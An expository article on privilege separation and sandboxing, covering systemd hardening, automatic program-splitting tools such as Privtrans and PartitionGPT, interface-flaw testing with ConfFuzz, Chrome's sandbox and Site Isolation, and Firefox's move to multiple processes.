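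Debian's package checker can flag service files that have no hardening, but the check is experimental and Debian's *Lintian tag* classes it as "pedantic". In 2023 Russell Coker proposed making low exposure scores a goal for a Debian release. Gullberg (2025), in *Systemd service hardening project*, still described the use of hardening as "pretty varied" and said Debian had no guidelines for it. He proposed a project to harden critical services, which the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega was willing to pay for if Debian approved a plan. Someone replied on the mailing list that plenty of critical services already had thorough settings, but that bind9, a DNS server written in C and often exposed to the internet, had none.

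In 2026, coresecret.dev's *AUDIT LYNIS* recorded similarly uneven scores for a Debian image. The logging service rsyslog scored 4.5, compared with 9.6 on Buck's machines in 2023, while cron and sshd still scored 9.6. The image was customised, so Debian may not be responsible for rsyslog's lower score.

### Before and after login

Buck doesn't try to harden sshd, because administrators use it to do their work. Alice's shell is a descendant of sshd and inherits most of the restrictions in sshd's service file. `ProtectHome=yes` would hide her files from her, and `NoNewPrivileges` would stop her from using sudo, which lets permitted users run commands as root. The service file has to allow everything that any user may do after logging in, so it allows the same things to a stranger who takes over sshd before logging in. sshd can restrict its worker much more tightly, because its own code determines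 when the login is complete.

Debian Wiki's *Service Sandboxing using systemd* warns that sandboxing protects the system and other services from a compromised service, but often does nothing to harden the service itself. For example, if `webd` gets its private pages back, no line in its service file can restrict them to logged-in visitors. This limit led Provos and colleagues to argue for splitting the program itself.

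## Can a tool split a program into privileged and unprivileged parts?

Splitting a program by hand takes a lot of work. For OpenSSH, people who knew the program well had to add or change nearly 4,000 lines. Since 2004, researchers have built tools that do much of the rewriting. But the programmer still has to specify what to protect, and the new boundary is often easy to attack because it runs through code that wasn't written to handle malicious callers.

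### Privtrans

One early aid was Privman, a library that Douglas Kilpatrick published in 2003. The programmer replaces each call that needs root with Privman's equivalent, which asks a privileged process to do the work. Brumley and Song (2004) write in *Privtrans* that the programmer has to make these replacements by hand, and that Privman only decides whether to allow access. If it lets a program read a private key, an attacker who later takes over the program can steal the key.

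Privtrans, Brumley and Song's own tool for C programs, finds the calls automatically. Suppose a programmer uses it on ping, which tests whether another machine is reachable. Ping needs root to create a raw socket, which lets a program build its own network packets. The programmer adds the mark `priv` to the variable that holds this socket, and Privtrans does the rest in three steps:

1. It spreads the mark. If any path through the program could copy a privileged value into another variable, that variable becomes privileged too. The analysis follows values from one function into the next.
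2. It picks out every call that takes a privileged argument, stores its result in a privileged variable, or runs a function that the programmer has marked.
3. It replaces each of these calls with a wrapper, which sends the arguments to a monitor and waits for the answer. The rest of the program becomes the worker.

When the version of ping produced by Privtrans runs, the monitor creates the socket, keeps its file descriptor, and gives the worker a random number that identifies it. To change a setting on the socket, the worker includes this number in its request. OpenSSH's monitor passes the descriptor of a new terminal to the worker, but Privtrans keeps the descriptor in the monitor so that a policy can control its use, for example by limiting how many packets ping sends.

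The first step marks too many variables as privileged, because it includes any variable that holds a privileged value on even one path. The worker therefore tracks which values are actually privileged as it runs, and makes a call itself if the call uses no privileged values.

Brumley and Song tried Privtrans on six programs, but measured the overall slowdown for only three:

| Program | Purpose | Lines of code | Marks added | Calls changed | Slowdown |
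|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chfn | Changes a user's contact details | 745 | 1 | 12 | – |
| chsh | Changes a user's login shell | 640 | 1 | 13 | – |
| ping | Tests network connections | 2,299 | 1 | 31 | 46% |
| thttpd | Web server | 21,925 | 4 | 13 | 6% |
| OpenSSH | Remote login | 98,590 | 2 | 42 | – |
| OpenSSL | Cryptography library | 211,675 | 2 | 7 | 15% |

Finding where to put the marks took about 20 minutes for OpenSSL, an hour and a half for ping and two hours for thttpd. Ping slowed down most because it sends a 4 KB block of data to the monitor and back for each reply. On average, a system call took 88 microseconds through a wrapper and 19 without one. Opening a file took 7.67 times as long as usual, compared with 19.6 times in Privman.

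A programmer who splits OpenSSL with Privtrans can keep a shared private key out of the servers that use it. Small businesses often use one certificate for both their web server and their mail server, so an attacker who breaks into either can steal the private key for both. With Privtrans, a single monitor holds the key and performs the private-key operations for both servers.

### How close did it come to the manual split?

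Brumley and Song also ran Privtrans on the last version of OpenSSH before the manual split. They marked the private keys and the authentication mechanism. The resulting monitor accepts only private-key operations and calls to PAM, and they consider it comparable to the manual version.

That judgement is mostly about which requests the monitor accepts. Brumley and Song covered only PAM logins, and they do not report testing their version against the flaws that Provos and colleagues had examined. They also avoided the hardest part of the manual split, which was continuing Alice's session in a process with her rights. They added a system call that lets the monitor change the worker's user ID, which is simpler than moving the session to a new process but works only on a modified kernel.

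Privtrans also leaves most of the monitor's policy to the programmer. A monitor that runs as root and opens files on request will open any file the worker names, unless the policy forbids it. Part of the policy can come from the original program's control flow, which shows the order in which it could make privileged calls. But if the program made a call inside a loop, this policy lets an attacker repeat the call indefinitely.

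If the programmer forgets a mark, testing will usually reveal it, because the worker tries something that the kernel refuses. Testing is less reliable for secrets, because if the worker can read a key without special rights, a missing mark leaves the key in the worker without causing an error.

### Pointers and traces

A pointer is an address in one process's memory, so another process cannot use it. A wrapper has to copy the data the pointer refers to, but a C pointer does not record the data's size. Brumley and Song therefore wrote the wrappers for common calls by hand, usually in fewer than 20 lines each. Privtrans also does not work out which pointers refer to the same data, so it can miss some uses of a privileged value, and the monitor never frees the memory that holds such values. Neither problem caused trouble in the six programs.

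PtrSplit (2017) extends automatic splitting to pointers in general. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research works on dividing programs, groups PtrSplit with Privtrans. With both tools, the programmer annotates the sensitive data, and the tool assigns whole functions to either a trusted or an untrusted part, which exchange messages. Neither tool can produce more than these two parts.

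Wedge (2008) leaves the programmer to decide where to divide the program. Its companion tool, Crowbar, helps with that decision by recording what the program's functions do during test runs. The parts then run as thread-like compartments that communicate through shared memory.

Static analysis considers every path through a program, so the divided program keeps working, but some parts get rights they never use. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that nobody has measured how large this excess is. A run-time trace shows only the rights that the program used during the test. For example, an SSH server needs its host key again when it renews its encryption keys. If no test session lasts long enough for that to happen, the trace will not show this need, and real sessions may fail. This is probably why only 5 of the 27 methods that the review compares rely on traces alone.

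Some tools need no marks from the programmer and divide a program by how data flows through it. The resulting splits can be weak, because a program's untrusted code may already handle its secrets, which makes the tool more likely to keep the two together. According to the review, the less a programmer tells a tool about what the program means, the less the tool can generally do to prevent leaks and misuse of the boundary.

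### Why the boundary is the hard part

In an undivided program, having a function check its caller's input adds little security. Both share the same memory, so an attacker who controls the caller can already change anything the function uses. After a split, an attacker may control the caller but be able to reach the privileged part only through that function, so any checks the function lacks become security holes.

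A tool called Cali can take Ghostscript, a library with a history of serious flaws, out of the image-processing program ImageMagick and run it in a separate process. But ImageMagick gives Ghostscript a function for reporting messages. The function copies each message to an address that Ghostscript supplies, without checking the address or the length. An attacker who has taken over Ghostscript can therefore write any data anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, so running Ghostscript in a separate process doesn't protect ImageMagick.

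*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) presents ConfFuzz, a testing tool built to find out how common such flaws are. ConfFuzz runs a program and simulates an attacker who controls one component, such as a library, by altering the arguments, return values or shared data that the component exchanges with the rest of the program. If the rest of the program crashes, ConfFuzz repeats the run with fewer alterations to find out which ones caused the crash.

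The researchers tested 25 applications at 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations, and recorded 15,371 crashes from 629 distinct flaws. Of these flaws, 379 let an untrusted component attack the program that used it, and the other 250 let the program attack a component meant to protect something, such as a key. Only three combinations had no flaws. In about three quarters of the combinations, an attacker could make the other side write to memory it should not have touched.

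Most of the tests used programs that nobody had divided, so the 629 flaws are mainly ones that would appear if someone split these programs without adding checks. To exploit them, an attacker would first have to take over one side of the split. ConfFuzz probably missed some flaws, because many of the tests exercised only part of an interface and the tool does not check for leaked data.

One attack extracts a private key from OpenSSL. Suppose a programmer isolates the encryption code together with its keys, and the rest of the program calls this function:

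```
encrypt(input, output, length, key)
```

The caller passes the addresses of the input and the key. An attacker who controls the caller can pass the address of the secret key as the input, and the address of a key they already know as the key. The function then encrypts the secret key with the known one, and the attacker decrypts the result without ever reading the protected memory directly. Privtrans makes this harder, because its worker has only a random number that stands for the key, and the monitor works on its own copies of the data it receives. Lefeuvre and colleagues would redesign the function to record which keys are valid and where they are, and to reject inputs that overlap them.

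The number of functions in an interface was a poor predictor of how many flaws it had. Apache's interface for add-on modules had only one function in the test but 71 flaws, the second-highest count. That function passes the module a record with more than 75 fields, over 60 percent of them pointers, many to other complex records. When the researchers moved the boundary to the library that does the module's text conversion, the number of flaws fell by a factor of 5.5. They found no flaws where data flowed only into the untrusted component, as when the login program `su` writes to an audit log.

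Even a hand-designed split can have such a flaw. Nginx's master process and its workers share memory that contains locks. If a worker crashes while holding a lock, the master releases the lock so that the other workers do not get stuck. An attacker who controls a worker can corrupt the lock and then crash the worker, which makes the master write to an address the attacker chooses. The damage is small because the master overwrites only bytes that match the worker's process ID. The flaw was about ten years old.

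### Why so few programs are split

In their 2024 review, Lefeuvre and colleagues also searched 1,520 widely installed Debian packages and found at most 56 that divide themselves into parts with different rights. With a few additions from elsewhere, they studied 61 systems, more than 40 of them from OpenBSD. People had chosen the boundaries by hand in all of them except Firefox, which isolates some libraries with a research tool called RLBox. Most of the 61 started out undivided, so the difficulty of dividing older programs does not explain why such tools are rarely used.

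The review gives several reasons why developers have not adopted the research tools. Many servers start a separate worker for each connection to protect visitors from each other, but the automatic tools cannot produce this split because they only separate one piece of code from another. Developers also want a service to keep running when one part crashes, and few of the tools address that. Most tools leave the programmer to write the checks at the boundary, which takes the most skill.

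Speed is another reason. Windows NT originally isolated its graphics code, but Microsoft reversed this in version 4.0 because it was too slow. Much recent research therefore uses processor features that can isolate parts of a program within a single process. Protection keys, for instance, label pages of memory and let a program quickly turn its access to the pages with a given label on or off. On Intel processors, any code in the process can do this, including an attacker's, so the program needs another safeguard. The CHERI processor design stops code from forging pointers. That would block attacks that depend on a forged address, but not those that use a valid pointer to the wrong data or call functions in the wrong order. Researchers are also still working on ways to split programs for enclaves, protected areas that even the operating system cannot read, as in *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction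 Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026).

Almost none of this hardware is used to split programs. Of the 61 systems, all but Firefox's library isolation and Google's V8 JavaScript engine depend on ordinary memory protection between processes. Many create a worker by copying the running process, which gives the worker all the program's data. To use a newer mechanism, their developers would first have to work out what the worker needs and send it explicitly. OpenSSH's developers have since done much of this work to divide sshd into three programs.

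### Letting a language model write the split

Language models can rewrite code without a wrapper for every call, but they make mistakes, so researchers have combined them with other checks. *Towards Secure Program Partitioning for Smart Contracts with LLM's In-Context Learning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes PartitionGPT, a tool that divides smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Anyone can normally read a smart contract's data, so the part that handles secrets moves to a protected environment.

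As with Privtrans, the developer marks the sensitive variables and static analysis finds the statements that depend on them. The model, GPT-4o mini, then writes the two parts. PartitionGPT checks its work in three ways:

- A compiler looks for errors, which the model then tries to fix.
- A simple rule rejects any version that leaves a sensitive statement in the public part.
- A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether the old and new versions always return the same values and make the same changes to stored data.

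Of 99 sensitive functions in 18 contracts, 78 percent ended up with a version that compiled and passed the checks. One failure involved an auction contract that counted its bidders. The original increased the count only for a new bidder, but the model's version also increased it when an existing bidder raised their offer. The code compiled and looked reasonable, so a developer could easily have missed the mistake without the third check.

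That check is limited because it follows each loop for at most five iterations, stops after ten minutes, and compares the two versions only when the parts cooperate. A split can pass all three checks and still have an interface that an attacker can misuse, which is the kind of flaw ConfFuzz tests for.

In *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026) try to get language models to fix these interface flaws. Their system gives the model a crash found by ConfFuzz, explains which side is untrusted, and suggests where to add a check. So far they have reported results for one flaw, in Apache with an isolated module. Without this help, GPT-5 put the fix in the intended place in two of ten runs. In five runs it put the check inside the untrusted module, where an attacker could remove it. The system chose the intended place every time.

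Choosing where to put the patch is only part of the repair. The patch calls a function that checks whether a pointer leads to usable memory, and Hu and colleagues assume that such a function exists. Even with this check, an attacker could pass a pointer to usable memory that contains corrupted data. Hu and colleagues planned to have ConfFuzz attack each patch with variations of the original crash, but they had not finished that part.

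## How does Chrome confine the code that processes web pages?

Google's engineers chose the privilege boundaries inside Chrome by hand and built them in before the browser's first release in 2008. Renderer processes parse web pages and run their scripts in a sandbox, and the browser process accesses files, the network and the screen for them. At first this design protected a user's computer from a malicious page but did little to protect the user's data on other websites. Google largely closed that gap on desktop computers in 2018. Attackers still escape from the sandbox, but they need an additional flaw to do it, sometimes in Windows rather than Chrome.

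### What each process does

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. The paper compares Chromium's structure to privilege separation in sshd. Unlike sshd, though, a browser runs as the person using it rather than as root. That person's rights are enough to read Alice's documents or install a program that keeps running after she closes the browser. In typical installations of Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, an attacker who took over the browser gained all of its user's rights.

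Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker can get a user to open a page and knows a flaw that lets the page run code of the attacker's choice. Even then, Chrome's design is meant to stop the attacker from installing persistent malware, recording what the user types in other programs, or stealing the user's files.

The renderer handles HTML, images and JavaScript, because the code that processes them is complicated and had a history of security flaws. It draws the page as a bitmap, and the browser process copies the bitmap to the screen. The browser process receives Alice's keystrokes first and passes them to a renderer only when she is typing in the page. It also keeps her cookies, history and saved passwords.

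The developers kept parsing out of the browser process even where this took extra steps. To show a website's icon, for example, the browser process downloads the image file and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a bitmap. The network code, however, read response headers and decompressed data inside the browser process, because moving that work would have made the code slower and more complicated.

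The renderer had about a million lines of code, and the browser process still had about 700,000. That is far too many to inspect line by line, unlike the 900 lines of sshd's monitor.

### How Alice uploads one file

If renderers could upload any file, an attacker who took one over could send all of Alice's documents to a server of their own. But webmail sites need attachments. Suppose Alice wants to attach `cv.pdf` to a message:

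1. She clicks the upload button on the page.
2. The browser process, not the renderer, opens the window for choosing a file.
3. Alice picks `cv.pdf`, and the browser process records that this renderer may upload it.
4. When the renderer asks to upload a file, the browser process checks the request against its record.

A request for `taxes.pdf` fails at the last step. Chrome treats Alice's choice of a file as permission to upload it, so it does not have to ask her to confirm. That permission lasts until the renderer exits and covers uploads to any website, which is probably broader than she intends. An attacker who took over the renderer could therefore send `cv.pdf` somewhere else, but could not send files she hadn't chosen.

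The browser process checks other requests in a similar way. Any renderer may ask for a web address, but most may not ask for a `file:` address, which points to a file on Alice's disk. Downloads go to one directory, and the browser process refuses certain file names that could give a renderer more rights.

### The sandbox on Windows

These checks are useful only if the renderer cannot open files itself. On Windows, each process has a token that lists the user and groups it acts for. Chrome gives the renderer a restricted token with a second list of groups, and Windows grants access only if both lists pass the check. According to the Chromium Blog (2008), the second list contains only the "NULL user", which never has permission for anything, so the renderer's access checks fail.

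Some parts of Windows have no permissions to check, so Chrome adds other restrictions, described in Chromium's *Sandbox*. A job object, which sets limits on a group of processes, stops the renderer from using the clipboard or starting other programs. Windows also lets programs on the same desktop send messages to each other's windows without a security check, so Chrome puts renderers on a separate, invisible desktop. Renderers also run at the lowest of Windows's five integrity levels, though this mostly repeats the other restrictions.

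The browser process acts as the sandbox's broker. It opens most of the resources a renderer needs and passes it the open handles, the Windows counterpart of file descriptors. Code inside the renderer also intercepts some Windows calls and forwards them to the broker, which checks them against a policy before carrying them out. An attacker who controls the renderer can skip this interception, but a direct call to Windows fails because of the restricted token.

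The sandbox needs no administrator rights, but it cannot protect everything. A USB stick formatted with FAT32 has no file permissions, so an attacker who controls a renderer can read and change its files. Chromium's developers also warn that a bug in Windows could let malicious code out, because there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling the operating system. They have, however, blocked calls to one kernel component, win32k.sys.

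### The sandbox on Linux

Chrome does not run as root, so its older method on Linux uses a small setuid-root program to prepare the sandbox and then give up root. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, this helper puts the renderer in separate namespaces, where it cannot see other processes or use the network directly. It also gives the renderer an empty, read-only root directory, drops its Linux capabilities and switches back to Alice's user ID. The renderer then runs under Alice's ID but cannot open her files itself. On newer systems, Chrome can use user namespaces instead of the helper.

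A seccomp filter forms a second layer. To write it, developers have to know every system call the renderer might make, including calls from libraries they did not write. Chromium also needs the first layer, partly because a filter alone cannot easily control network access.

### Testing the design on other browsers' flaws

To estimate how much the split would help, Barth and colleagues collected the 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. For each one, they worked out which part of Chromium would have contained the faulty code:

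| Flaws | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Those that allowed arbitrary code execution | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

Of the 87 renderer flaws, 38 let an attacker run arbitrary code. Those 38 were 70.4 percent of the 54 flaws in total that allowed this. In Chromium, the sandbox would have confined that code.

The sandbox would not have helped with the 11 flaws in the browser process. Eight of these were failures to check input properly, not memory errors. The browser passed the input to the operating system, for example when it asked Windows to open another program. Barth and colleagues argue that sandboxing more of the browser would not fix such flaws, because some part of it must still call the operating system. OpenSMTPD made the same kind of mistake when it passed a sender's address to a shell.

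Four of the five unclassified flaws involved ActiveX, Internet Explorer's system for plug-ins. By default, Chromium ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with all of Alice's rights, because they would not have worked inside it. Chromium would therefore probably not have confined attacks through similar flaws in its own plug-ins. Many of the less serious renderer flaws would also have remained, such as one in Firefox that revealed the address of the previous page.

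Parsing code seems to have more than its share of serious flaws, whereas Provos and colleagues assumed that bugs are spread evenly through a program. The renderer had about 59 percent of Chromium's code but would have had 78 percent of the code-execution flaws that Barth and colleagues could classify. However, those flaws came from other browsers, whose code may be distributed differently.

A bigger weakness is that the sample came from browsers that did not separate the renderer from the browser process, so it could not include flaws in how Chromium's processes communicate. Attackers later exploited some of these flaws.

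Before release, Chromium's XML library had a flaw that let a page include the contents of any address, including a file on the user's disk. When the developers tried this, the browser process refused to fetch the file but did fetch pages from other websites.

### Keeping websites apart

That test showed the main gap in the 2008 design. The browser process let each renderer act for any site, so an attacker who took one over could get Alice's cookies and saved passwords for every site. Barth and colleagues knew this and relied on the renderer to keep sites apart. Netscape's confined DNS helper had the same weakness.

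Google's engineers were already working on this when researchers published Spectre in 2018. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. A processor discards the result of a wrong guess, but the work leaves traces in its cache that a program can detect by measuring how long memory takes to respond. Researchers showed that a page's JavaScript could use these traces to read data elsewhere in its own renderer. The attack did not need a bug in the browser, so Chrome could no longer rely on the renderer to keep two sites' data apart.

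*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome now limits each renderer to one site. If a news page contains a frame from Alice's bank, the frame runs in a different renderer. When a renderer requests cookies or saved passwords, the browser process checks which site the renderer belongs to. It can shut down a renderer that requests another site's data, because an uncompromised renderer would not do so.

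Separate processes were not enough to protect a site's data, because pages may load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request Alice's bank statement as if it were an image. The image would not display, but the statement would already be in the attacker's renderer. Chrome's network code therefore blocks HTML, XML and JSON data from other sites. Many websites label their files incorrectly, so Chrome also checks the start of each file before blocking it. Going by labels alone would have blocked 20 percent of responses, but with this check Chrome blocks less than 1 percent.

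The project took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines. Browser makers had also tried making clocks less precise and changing how they compile JavaScript, but Reis and colleagues found the first easy to get around and the second incomplete and sometimes slow. They measured the cost of Site Isolation among Chrome users on Windows in October 2018:

| Measure | Without | With | Increase |
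|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2.25% |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28.3% |

Overall, memory use rose by 9 to 13 percent. Most pages loaded almost as fast as before because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network. Going back or forward slowed down more because those pages often come from the computer's cache, so Chrome spends little time waiting for the network.

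Google received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data in the six months before Site Isolation, and two in the six months after. Site Isolation limited the damage from both of the later flaws. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Site Isolation working as designed.

Site Isolation still leaves some data exposed. Images, videos and scripts from other sites can enter a renderer, and `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` count as one site. Site Isolation also relies on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated all sites on desktop computers since version 67, but on Android it has isolated only sites that users log into, starting with version 77.

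### The Rule of 2

Site Isolation gave each renderer less to steal, but the browser process still had to handle data from strangers. Chromium's developers have a guideline for deciding how to write such code, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to pick no more than two of these:

- input from an untrustworthy source
- a language without memory safety, such as C or C++
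- high privilege

Any process with the rights of the user's own account counts as highly privileged. A C++ program that decodes PNG images from the web already handles untrusted input in a memory-unsafe language, so it has to run in a sandbox. It can then send the browser process plain pixels, which are much simpler to handle than a PNG file. Chrome handled website icons the same way in 2008.

A programmer can also remove one of the other two risks, either by writing the code in a memory-safe language or by having Chrome verify cryptographically that the data comes from Google. For example, Chromium's developers replaced their C++ JSON parser with one written in Rust, so the parser can now run in the browser process.

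The rule mainly addresses memory errors. This was a sensible priority, because in March 2019 all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical flaws were obviously memory corruption. But a program in a memory-safe language can still pass a dangerous command to the operating system, as the browsers in the 2008 study did.

Chromium's developers admit that some of their code breaks the rule. They have moved the network code from the browser process into its own, but it is written in C++, handles untrusted data and, on Windows, does not run in a sandbox by default. Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* explains that services recently moved out of the browser process may run without a sandbox at first, and the developers tighten the restrictions gradually. Until they do, an attacker who takes over such a service may gain almost as much access as before the move. Graphics code also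 runs in its own process, which has fewer restrictions than a renderer.

Another barrier, the V8 sandbox, is inside the renderer. V8 is Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a memory error in it often lets an attacker change the engine's data. The V8 sandbox is designed to confine the damage to one region of the renderer's memory, so that the attacker needs a second flaw to take over the whole process. V8 still runs in the renderer process, which the usual sandbox continues to confine.

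### Escapes in real attacks

In March 2025 Kaspersky discovered attackers using a Chrome sandbox escape against media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia. The victims only had to click a link in an email. The attack used at least two exploits. The first ran code in the browser, and the second escaped the sandbox. The researchers did not obtain the first. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) records the flaw behind the escape as an incorrect handle in Mojo, the system Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. The flaw was therefore in the boundary between processes, and the 2008 study's method could not count flaws of that kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* reports that the attackers seem to have used tools from Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company.

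In 2026, spies used an exploit chain called BlueMoon that bypassed the browser process. According to CyberScoop, it combined two flaws in V8 with one in Windows, and attackers exploited all three before patches were available. Security Affairs' *Four Nation-State Actors Used the Same Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Kit* reports that the chain took control of V8's data, broke out of the V8 sandbox and then exploited the Windows kernel. Four groups used it within 12 days. Chromium's developers had warned about this route, and better checks in the browser process would not have blocked it.

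Google fixed eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). It had fixed seven more in 2026 by 8 September, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). The first flaw of 2026, in code that handles page styles, let attackers run code, but only inside the sandbox. Another, fixed in April, was in graphics code and was useful only to an attacker who had already taken over a renderer, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026).

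In November 2026 Google fixed another exploited flaw, this one in libxslt, a 27-year-old library. According to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code*, an attacker would generally need a second flaw to install malware, but could still read or change data available to the renderer. Later that month Google removed the feature that used the library from Chrome, as it had planned for a year.

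These cases show that the sandbox makes attackers do more work, but not how often it stops them. Google usually says little about how attackers used a flaw, and an attack that fails inside the sandbox may never become public.

### What an escape costs

Google's rewards for reporting flaws give a rough idea of how much harder it is to escape the sandbox than to run code in a renderer. In spring 2026 it offered up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits that takes over the browser process. At the same time it stopped paying special bonuses for running code in a renderer, because AI had made such demonstrations "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M* (2026).

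The researchers who reported the two V8 flaws in BlueMoon received far less. One reward was $1,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026), and the other was $2,500. Google released each fix about a month after the flaw was reported.

The gap is narrower for single flaws. Under the prices Google announced in October, a memory error in the browser, network or graphics process can earn up to $20,000, compared with $8,000 in a renderer and $5,000 for a flaw in the V8 sandbox. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) adds that escapes that don't involve memory errors can also earn up to $20,000. Much of the $250,000 is therefore probably for combining several flaws into a working attack.

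Rewards are only what one buyer chooses to pay, and spyware companies may pay more. Google limited the full-chain bonuses to four in April, and OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* reports that it had paid all four by October. Several teams or individuals could evidently produce a working escape in 2026, even though one was expensive.

Escapes may also be getting easier to find. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a Google system based on its Gemini model found one that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It could have let an attacker who controlled a renderer read local files, which the 2008 design was supposed to prevent. Two Chrome releases in 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google attributes the increase to better detection, not worse code. But AI also helps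 attackers work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw before users have updated, so Google is testing two security updates a week.

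## What did it take to split browsers built as a single process?

Firefox originally ran its user interface and every web page in one process. Mozilla, which develops it, began moving pages into separate renderers in 2009 and declared the project complete in 2018. Giving each website its own renderer took until late 2021. Add-ons took the longest to deal with because they could access both the browser and the pages directly. Apple's WebKit avoided some of this work by giving applications a new programming interface, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer did so by splitting up less of the browser.

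### Why add-ons stood in the way

Mozilla's developers were considering splitting Firefox into several processes before Google announced Chrome, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Electrolysis*, named after the project. They began with plug-ins such as Flash, which already communicated with the browser through a defined interface. Firefox 3.6.4 moved these into their own process in June 2010, according to Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Archive*.

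Firefox add-ons used the same building blocks as Firefox itself and could replace almost any part of it. For example, an add-on that increased the contrast of web pages ran in the browser's main window and changed each page's contents directly in memory. Once Firefox moved pages to a separate renderer process, the add-on could no longer reach those contents.

*How Chrome Code Touches Content*, a planning post from the project, lists other coding practices that would break. (Mozilla uses "chrome" to mean the browser's own interface, not Google's browser.) Many add-ons relied on events such as mouse clicks passing from the page into the browser window. Ad blockers watched network requests and looked up which page had made them. Firefox's own interface code did similar things, so one developer first turned off the nonessential features and converted a small part of the rest.

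In June 2011, Mozilla's planners called compatibility with as many extensions as possible "the overriding technical constraint" (*Electrolysis/Firefox/20110603*, 2011). They did not know how many add-ons would break. By October, a tool for analysing add-on code still crashed on one or two thousand add-ons and could not handle Adblock Plus, one of the most popular. Firebug, a web development tool with 2.5 million users, might work only in a single process (Mozilla, *Electrolysis/Meetings/2011-10-13*, 2011).

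Mozilla put the project on hold in 2011 and resumed it in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015). In between, its developers tried to make the single-process browser more responsive, as Mozilla's *Getting snappy* (2012) describes. Brendan Eich, then a senior figure at Mozilla, later said that one source of trouble had been the belief that Jetpack, a cleaner add-on system, could replace all the old add-ons, according to Internet News' *Mozilla Set to Revive Electrolysis for Firefox Process Threading*.

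### When the browser waits for a page

To keep old add-ons working, the developers built cross-process object wrappers. An add-on can use a wrapper like an ordinary object from the page. When the add-on reads the page's title, for example, the wrapper sends a synchronous message to the renderer, and the browser process stops until the reply arrives.

In sshd the worker waits for the monitor, whereas the wrappers made the privileged process wait for the one running untrusted code. A busy page could then freeze the whole browser, which the developers had hoped to prevent. Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Extension Compatibility* calls this the fundamental disadvantage of synchronous wrappers.

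The two processes could also end up waiting for each other. If a renderer is waiting for the browser process when an add-on asks for the page's title, neither can continue. The obvious remedy is to let a waiting process handle incoming messages, but then it may handle them too early. Suppose the browser process sends a renderer two messages:

1. Create an object called A.
2. Do something with A.

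While creating A, the renderer runs code that must send a request to the browser process and wait for the reply. During the wait, the renderer starts handling the second message and fails because A is only half built. The Firefox developers ran into this problem when opening a tab and loading a script into it.

David Anderson proposed a narrower rule in *Add urgent message semantics*. A waiting renderer would answer only "urgent" messages, the kind that wrappers used, and leave the others in the queue. It could not send its own messages while answering. Renderers also never received wrappers for the browser's objects, partly because the two processes would then have had to agree on when to free the memory. With these rules, Adblock and NoScript ran unmodified. One developer still worried about the order of messages and objected that "seems to have worked" was not a high enough standard. His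 caution was reasonable, since a later bug report to Mozilla describes a renderer and the browser process stuck waiting for each other after a script made a synchronous call.

The lasting solution was to make add-ons send a small script to the renderer. The script runs alongside the page and returns only the result, so the browser process never has to wait. Conley, a Mozilla engineer, warned that old-style add-ons would otherwise be "super-sluggish". Mozilla's *IPDL* documentation for Firefox still strongly discourages synchronous messages.

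### Retiring the old add-ons

In August 2015 Mozilla announced that it would phase out the old add-on system. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015) introduced the replacement, WebExtensions, which gives add-ons a fixed set of functions largely compatible with Chrome's. BetaNews' *Chrome extensions coming to Firefox as Mozilla unveils major changes* reported that the transition was planned to take 12 to 18 months, but it took about 27.

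Meanwhile, Firefox had to work both with and without separate renderers, because users with incompatible add-ons stayed on the old design. The dates below come from Mozilla's *Electrolysis*, the project's main page:

| Firefox version | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | August 2016 | One renderer for all pages, at first for 1% of users who had no add-ons or accessibility tools |
| 49 | September 2016 | Extended to users with a few tested add-ons, or with WebExtensions |
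| 50 | November 2016 | Extended to add-ons that their authors had marked as compatible |
| 54 | June 2017 | Several renderers, four by default |
| 57 | November 2017 | Only WebExtensions supported |

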